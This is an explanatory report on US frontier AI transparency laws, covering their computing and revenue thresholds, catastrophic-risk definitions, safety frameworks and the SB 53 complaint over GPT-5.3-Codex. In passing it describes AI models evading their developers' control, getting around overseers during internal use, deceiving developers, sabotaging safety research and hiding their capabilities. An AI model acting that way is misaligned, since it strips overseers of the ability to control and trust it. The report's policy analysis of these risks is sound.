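# Transparency laws for frontier AI in the United States and their limits

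## How frontier AI bills came about and where they stand

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a government office. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025. Congress has not, although members of both parties introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The laws apply to only a handful of companies, because few others can pay for enough computation to build a model that meets the legal definitions.

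Most of these laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), regardless of how well it performs. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information but lets it decide whether to develop or release a model. Under California's law, for example, a developer must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days but may keep the model running in the meantime. A substantive control is a rule or official power that determines what a developer may build, use or release, regardless of what it has disclosed. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent risk of catastrophe. An omnibus bill combines rules on many subjects. In June 2026,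 the Great American AI Act combined frontier safety with teacher training and the liquid cooling of data centres.

### Three states legislate

California's SB 1047 was the first of these bills to reach a governor's desk. It would have governed how developers test and control their models as well as what they publish. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the next year. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

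SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which is their own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In these laws, that means roughly a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage from listed kinds of model behaviour. Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, which the statute lists by type. New York's RAISE Act has a very similar structure and takes effect in January 2027.

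Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, by adding an independent third-party audit of large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* traced smaller differences between the states in June, before SB 315 was signed. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, and both require large developers to keep current ownership filings with a state agency. A company that trains one model and sells it nationwide therefore already faces multiple deadlines and sets of forms, though the plans and reports themselves are nearly interchangeable.

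Some states tried but did not get this far. Utah's HB 286, which used the same 10^26 threshold and would have required public safety plans and incident reports, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Virginia's legislature considered licensing private bodies to assess developers but settled for a law, SB 384, that orders a study of the idea.

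### The Great American AI Act and its division

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as adding to the many federal frameworks already proposed.

Most of those pages had little to do with frontier models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the first title contained the frontier rules, higher penalties for fraud that uses AI, and a study of government pressure on AI companies over content. The second would have required employers to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, and the Labor Department to publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive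 to AI. The third would have extended to 2035 a 2015 law that lets companies share cybersecurity information without antitrust concerns. The last covered research and international cooperation, and would have written into law a national pool of data and computing for researchers.

In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan explained why they put all this in one bill. They argued that protection should not depend on where a person lives, because the most advanced systems come from one state and reach users in all fifty. They also said that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties."

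IAPP's *A view from DC* called it "probably not a coincidence" that the draft appeared so soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. The sponsors could also learn from a recent failure. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which showed that a ban on state rules alone lacked the votes. The draft would displace less state law, for a shorter time, and paired this with federal duties in the same field. Its money for research, schools and workers gave members with no strong view on frontier safety a reason to vote for it. The sponsors did not describe it that way, but omnibus bills usually work like this, and the explanation fits what they wrote.

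The bargain lost support even among Democrats. Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes the party as divided between compromise with Republicans and much more sweeping regulation.

Committee jurisdiction was the more procedural obstacle. In the House, the Speaker refers a bill to every committee whose subject it touches, and each can hold hearings, rewrite its part or take no action. The draft's layoff notices amend labour law and its fraud penalties amend the criminal code, which fall under different committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if filed as a single bill.

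The drafters therefore split the text into separate bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The bills that went to the House Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena gives eleven both as the number of bills made from the draft and as the number that cleared the Science Committee, so the full count is uncertain. The split let the research and education parts move quickly, but left the contested frontier rules to proceed without them.

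That part became the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Even this reduced bill went to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records a referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee.

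The sponsors revised the text after seven weeks of comment. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors narrowed the clause on state law to the catastrophic-risk matters that the bill regulates, a change that won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. They also added the power to suspend a model. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations, whereas the June draft had protected them from retaliation.

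### What each measure requires

The table compares the three state laws with the two federal texts. The state entries draw on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, and the FRONTIER Act entry draws on the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to assess developers.

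| Measure | Framework | Model report | Incident report | Outside audit | Power to stop a model | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | No | No | Enacted; in force January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | Yes, by a third party | No | Signed July 2026 |
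| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes, by a licensed IVO every six months | No, though attorneys general could seek injunctions against violations | Discussion draft; sponsors divided it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (as introduced) | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce | Yearly compliance audit; ongoing IVO assessment for the very largest developers | Yes, by emergency order of the Secretary of Commerce | In House committee since 23 July 2026 |

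The measures differ little in the first three columns. A developer that complies with SB 53 has done most of the paperwork that any of the others would require, and the federal texts are closer to copies of the state model than alternatives to it. The measures differ more in the columns to the right. Illinois requires an outside auditor, the June draft would have had the government license the auditors, and only the FRONTIER Act lets an official halt anything.

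That last power is deliberately narrow. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. For every other entry in the table, the heaviest penalty is a fine. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. The federal texts set fines of $1 million per violation per day, and the FRONTIER Act raises that to $10 million for defying an emergency order.

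### Congress at the end of 2026

Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. He said the separated pieces of the omnibus might be recombined into one bill after the committees had finished with them, for a floor vote in December.

There is no sign that either step has happened. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), an overview from 4 December, describes bills and discussion drafts circulating in Congress with no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, and it mentions no hearing or vote on a frontier bill. The hearings Congress did hold that week concerned the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. A vote later in December is still technically possible. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends,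 and the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. H.R. 9925 and the science bills would then need sponsors to reintroduce them.

Democrats won control of both chambers of the new Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AI may have contributed to the result. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

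Democrats have large majorities but still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. President Trump, who has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, can veto bills that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which on the November numbers would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

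This is why the partnership between Trahan and Obernolte matters. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require developers to report more kinds of incident and would subject recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement) to disclosure duties and audits.

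Trahan is in a stronger position than she was in June. She sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects the Democrat Frank Pallone to chair from January. But the June draft offered Republicans a single national standard in exchange for federal duties, and a version that lets stricter state laws stand withdraws much of that offer. That version should pass a Democratic House more easily than the July bill would have. It is unclear whether it can win the Republican votes described above, and Obernolte's hesitation is not encouraging.

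Her bill will be one of several federal proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a ban on artificial superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. A bipartisan group led by Representative Sara Jacobs has published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November and will bring his own federal agenda.

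Some Democrats want to solve the jurisdiction problem by creating a select committee on AI. It could handle work that would otherwise be divided among eight committees, provided the House let it write bills as well as investigate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint House-Senate committee, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports the idea.

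## Which developers, models and risks the laws cover

These laws apply to a developer when it trains a model using enough computing power. The developer's size determines how many duties it has, and the legal definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers its safety plan must address. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act share most of their wording on these points, with a few important differences.

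### The computing threshold

Both texts define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Neither text covers a system built only to predict protein shapes, however much computing went into it.

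The threshold came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators kept the number. No formula ties it to a particular danger. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known large model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was roughly five times that, so it would cover the next generation of models but not the products already on sale. The legislative findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, describe the aim as following the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

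The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original run is below the threshold, but another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes it a frontier model. Computing used to run the finished model does not count, even though a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems.

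Under SB 53, a start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own does not become a frontier developer, even though the result is still a frontier model. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less explicit, but the natural reading gives the same result. The bill also counts computing for any "other substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Releasing weights takes almost no computing, so this definition looks like a drafting error.

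The larger problem is that better methods and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing. Suppose the computing needed halves every year. An ability that first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations would take 10^26 two years later and 5 × 10^25 the year after. At that point, a newcomer could reproduce it without having to report to anyone. A newcomer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and neither text specifies whether the large model's computing counts.

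California's legislators acknowledged this gap in their findings. They wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

### Company size

SB 53 began without a revenue test. In July 2025 a committee added a threshold of $100 million a year to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September the threshold was $500 million, and the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this in a second analysis among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The enacted law defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer,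 that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

Other drafters copied that figure. The draft Great American AI Act used it as its test, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), and so did Utah's failed HB 286, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The FRONTIER Act replaced it with two tiers based on revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. A large frontier developer has both revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A very large one has both revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Spending covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, and it counts in full even if the company's accounts spread the cost over several years.

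The lower tier's revenue threshold is easy to meet, because $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's figure. The monthly calculation also covers fast-growing companies sooner. A company whose sales rise sharply in February 2026 does not count as large under California's SB 53 until January 2027, because SB 53 counts only revenue from the last full calendar year.

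### Three developers under both texts

The figures in these cases are invented.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a frontier model, $4 billion of AI spending and $15 million of revenue over three years | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large |
| Established company with a frontier model, $30 billion of revenue a year and $12 billion of AI spending over three years | Large | Very large |
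| Small firm whose model matches the leaders but took 6 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered |

Surprisingly, the laboratory stays in the lowest tier. The spending test seems designed for a company like this, with billions from investors and hardly any customers, but the laboratory would also need $50 million in revenue to move up. In the lowest tier, it must report incidents and publish a short report on any model it releases, but it doesn't have to publish a safety plan. If its sales rise to $20 million a year, it becomes large under the FRONTIER Act after three years. California would not treat it as large until it earned $500 million a year.

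SB 53 counts all of the established company's revenue, including sales unrelated to AI. This makes it stricter in one situation, where the company has trained a single frontier model and spent only $600 million on AI over three years. The company would then count as large in California but fall in the lowest federal tier.

Ownership could also affect which developers are covered. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates under direct or indirect control. The federal definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a laboratory owned directly by a large technology company might not have to add its parent's revenue to its own. The sponsors probably did not intend this.

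The small firm has no obligations under either text, and it would still have none if it earned $2 billion a year. California encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models, but this firm is not a frontier developer. The Secretary of Commerce also could not use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power against the firm's model, because that power applies only to frontier models.

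### What counts as catastrophic risk

Both texts define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to mass casualties or very large property damage. The model need not be the only cause of the harm. A risk can qualify before anyone is hurt, but neither text sets a probability at which a risk becomes material. The definition covers the development, storage, use and deployment of a model, so it includes risks from models that the company keeps for internal use and from models that thieves could copy from its servers.

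The harm must come from a single incident that either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count under either text.

It must also come about by a listed route:

- **Help with weapons.** SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons, and covers any assistance that is not publicly available.
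- **Unsupervised conduct.** This means conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- **Loss of control.** The model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act differ on cyber weapons. For example, a criminal gang might direct a model step by step as it writes malware that does $2 billion of damage. SB 53 would not cover this risk, because it does not list help with cyber weapons, and its provision on unsupervised conduct by a model would not apply when the gang was supervising closely. The FRONTIER Act would cover the risk if the model gave help that the gang could not have found in public. California's July 2025 text would also have covered it, because it listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but legislators later removed the reference to assistance.

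Both definitions centre on misuse and on models that act against people, so they probably do not cover accidents caused by a model's mistake. If a model that helps run a power grid makes an error and 60 people die in the blackout, it has not helped anyone build a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and a person who made the same error would not normally be guilty of murder.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The second covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, which mostly repeats the main rule. The third covers information already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A recipe printed in a textbook is therefore excluded, but one available only from a rival's chatbot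 is not, which prevents developers from excusing their own models by pointing to each other's.

The exclusion for public information will be difficult to apply. A model might gather steps from forty scientific papers, correct the mistakes and guide a novice through the work. Every fact would be public, but the guidance would not exist anywhere else. The better reading is that this guidance is not substantially similar to the published papers, since the papers alone would not have helped the novice much, but a developer could argue that it is.

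### Harm spread over many incidents

If a model with no human oversight stole $2,000 from each of a million people over six months, the $2 billion loss would be large enough to count, and theft is one of the causes of harm that the laws list. Whether the laws cover the thefts would depend only on whether a million of them are a "single incident", a phrase neither law defines.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which clearly covers a six-month campaign. The enacted law kept only "single incident", though it lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. A court might still treat one coordinated campaign as a single incident, but the developer would have a strong counterargument because legislators removed the wording that clearly covered it. The FRONTIER Act also uses only "single incident".

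Limiting the definition makes some sense, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will eventually contribute to more than 50 serious injuries, and a law that added them all up would treat every popular model as a potential catastrophe. But the July wording had largely dealt with that problem. A theft campaign by a single model is easy to describe as one scheme, while it is hard to say the same of sixty poisonings by strangers who each consulted the same model. The shorter phrase makes it unclear whether either case would count. Laws on fraud and product liability can still apply after the harm, but a developer could leave such a theft campaign out of the safety plan it has to publish.

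### Compute, revenue or capability

SB 53 lists qualities of a good coverage test: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple to apply, and outsiders should be able to check the result. A test based on computing power does well on the first two because companies plan their training runs in advance. Outsiders can estimate the computing power used from the number of chips and the length of the run, but the developer holds the exact records.

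One objection to the compute threshold is that it measures the resources used to train a model, not what the model can do. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two decisions can be reconciled because SB 1047 would have restricted what developers could release, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report, so an imprecise threshold does less harm. Defenders of the threshold can also argue that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs, so covering those runs gives the public the earliest warning. This argument does not address later models that reproduce those abilities at lower cost.

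Revenue tests place the cost of compliance on companies that can afford it, and they use figures that accountants already check. But revenue reflects how many customers a company has, which is a poor guide to danger, as the laboratory in the table illustrates. A spending test tracks danger more closely, but it gives companies more to dispute, such as how much of a shared data centre's cost is "attributable to" AI development.

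A capability test would target the danger directly. If a model can guide an amateur to a working pathogen, its training budget hardly matters, and the small firm in the table would be covered. But nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Small developers would have to run expensive tests just to learn that they were exempt, and a developer that wanted to stay exempt would have a reason not to test thoroughly.

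SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act consider capability only after applying the other tests. Large developers must then set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and check their frontier models against them. Neither text lets an official designate a model below the compute threshold on evidence of a specific dangerous capability, though adding that power could close much of the remaining gap.

### Moving the thresholds

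The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The thresholds would be reviewed at least every two years, only to decide "whether an increase is warranted", and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

There is a case for raising the thresholds, because as chips get cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations while remaining well behind the leaders, and inflation will push more of them over the dollar amounts. But the bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold because they let dangerous abilities appear in models trained with less computing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described the power in July as calibrated to reach the developers whose activities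 present catastrophic risk. Raising a threshold can only remove developers from coverage, so covering new ones below it would take another act of Congress. Trahan had not released the full text of her November rewrite by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is unclear whether she will keep the rule that allows only increases.

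California considered a similar restriction. The July 2025 text of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered, but barred the office from adding less wealthy developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new law. Legislators then removed this power. The enacted version requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend raising or lowering the threshold, but only the legislature can change it. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as SB 53's purposes allow, so a higher federal threshold could lead California to raise its own.

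## What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish one frontier AI framework that covers all its frontier models, and a separate transparency report for each model it releases.

### The frontier AI framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a developer's framework must address. Among the central topics, the developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests models against them. One threshold might be the ability to guide a biology student through growing a dangerous virus. The developer must also describe the mitigations it applies when a model reaches a threshold, such as filters that block certain questions. It must explain how it reviews the test results and mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively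 inside the company, and how it uses outside parties to check both.

The developer must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a theft can undo most of the other precautions.

The framework must separately explain how the developer assesses and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the people or software overseeing it. A company may use a new model in its own research for months before any customer sees it, and filters designed for customers do little about a model that misbehaves on the company's own servers.

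Under governance, the company must describe how it makes sure that its staff carry out the plan. It could, for example, rely on a named executive or a committee with power to delay a release. The remaining topics are the use of recognised standards, the response to critical safety incidents, and the events that prompt an update.

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, but it does not define a good approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. On that reading, a developer could meet the requirement on outside testing by writing that it seldom uses outside testers.

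The FRONTIER Act's list of nine topics has no separate entry for applying mitigations, although a later entry requires the developer to review "such mitigation". It also has none for the risks of internal use. These gaps probably matter little in practice, because the bill defines a framework as a plan to assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, and the developer must still explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. This last requirement is stricter than SB 53's, which covers only extensive internal use.

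### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others. The basic report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A substantially modified version of an existing model needs a new report.

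Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, state how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else they did to follow their framework for that model. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading laboratories already publish with new models.

The committee's analysis explains the purpose of the publication requirements by comparison with tobacco companies, which knew about the link between smoking and lung cancer and concealed it. It also notes that existing model documents vary widely in depth, so one model can look safer than another only because its developer wrote less about it. SB 53 standardises the headings but lets developers decide how much detail to include under them.

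Developers do not have to publish a report on a model that they use only internally or share mainly for evaluation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made them publish risk assessments for internal models too. Legislators instead required developers to send summaries of these assessments, normally every three months, to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot obtain the summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

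SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that publishes no report breaks the law without facing that fine. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act applies its penalty to any frontier developer. The bill also requires reports to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare models. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may postpone publication if it sends the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce in the meantime.

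### Training data and labels

Two other California transparency laws are easy to confuse with SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers to publish documentation about the data they used to train generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, concerns marking the content these systems produce. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start date to August 2026.

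| Publication | Subject | Who must provide it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (SB 53) | How a company manages catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Standing document, reviewed yearly |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | One model's uses and limits, plus risk results if the developer is large | All frontier developers | At or before release |
| Training-data summary (AB 2013) | What data went into a system | Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians, with no computing threshold | Before the system becomes available |
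| Content label (SB 942) | Whether AI made an image, video or recording | Providers with more than a million monthly users | With the content |

A training-data summary could reveal that a model learned from copyrighted novels, and a label helps viewers recognise a fake video, but neither shows whether the model can help someone build a weapon or gives information about the company's safety tests. A small image generator could fall under AB 2013 and have no duties under SB 53.

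The federal AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, is closer to AB 2013 but overlaps somewhat with the transparency report. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, set disclosure rules for the largest models. Beyer wanted "some insight into how they're being trained and how they're being tested" without making companies give away their algorithms.

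Critics raised two objections to the bill. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought companies might distrust rules from an agency accused of politicisation. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, argued that the bill would mainly create new ways to sue. His objection is reasonable for training data, since AI companies already face copyright claims and a published list of sources could help the plaintiffs. It is weaker for safety frameworks, which need not mention any author's work.

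### A plan that binds its author

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Several companies had already published frameworks voluntarily, but a company that broke its promises mainly risked embarrassment. Now the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to follow its framework, even if nobody has been hurt. This lets the state enforce safety rules for each company without writing them itself.

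The drawback is that a precise promise is easier to break. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a set of virology questions until two outside laboratories have tested its safeguards. A rival promises "appropriate safeguards, informed by expert judgement" for models of elevated risk. Both then build models that score 70%. The first developer releases its model after testing by only one laboratory, and the second does so with no outside testing. The first developer has broken its plan and therefore the law. The second did less, but the Attorney General would struggle to prove that its safeguards were not "appropriate".

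A lawyer for the first company would advise it to write a vaguer plan next year, and SB 53 allows this. If a developer materially changes its plan, it must publish the new plan and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't clearly require the developer to publish the change before acting on it. A company might loosen its plan on 1 March, release a model under the looser terms on 2 March and publish the change at the end of the month. The better reading is that an unpublished plan cannot replace the published one, but the text is ambiguous.

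There are some limits on how vague a plan can be. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a plan that ignored one of the ten topics would be a violation. Customers and researchers can also compare plans and ask why one company promises so much less than another. Developers may also have a good reason to be vague, because a fixed score on a fixed set of questions may be a poor measure of danger a year later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's basic approach on similar grounds. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. It also lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices that California has to make early.

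SB 53 gives no state office the power to set that level by regulation, but the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to do so. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks that address every topic on the federal list, and would then review them at least once a year. Developers would not owe their first frameworks until a year after enactment, so they should have the rules before they write their plans. A rule could require each plan to name its tests, state a threshold for each danger and explain what happens when a model crosses it, which the rival's promise of "appropriate safeguards" would not satisfy.

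How much this helps depends on who writes the rules, because the bill does not specify how demanding the minimum requirements must be. An Under Secretary who disliked regulation could issue little more than a list of headings. A very strict one might require every plan to withhold any model above a certain threshold. The Under Secretary would then be controlling which models a company may release, not just what it must disclose. It is uncertain whether the power to set "minimum requirements" for a plan extends that far.

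### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI classifies its models by risk under a safety plan called the Preparedness Framework. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the release was the first that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

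According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

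OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

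Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without help. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

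The argument about timing seems hard to rebut. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons, so OpenAI could have amended the sentence in January. An explanation in one model's safety report does not amend the framework, and if companies could reinterpret their frameworks at each release, the frameworks would bind them very little. The argument about autonomy is harder to judge from outside, because it depends on internal tests and expert opinions that OpenAI has published only in part.

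SB 53's exception for statements made in good faith covers only the ban on false or misleading statements, not the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might reduce the penalty without excusing the violation. The court would first have to decide whether to resolve ambiguity in a plan for or against the developer, and SB 53 contains no rule on this. In contract disputes, judges often read unclear terms against the party that wrote them, but they tend to read penalties narrowly.

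A finding against OpenAI could also discourage caution, since OpenAI classified the model as High without being sure that it belonged there. If a cautious classification creates legal duties, an uncertain developer has a reason to choose the lower category next time.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a wider pattern in which companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with a release. It objects that companies both write the standards and grade themselves against them. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

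### What the Attorney General has done since

In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the Attorney General can bring a penalty case under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not take its complaint to court under that law.

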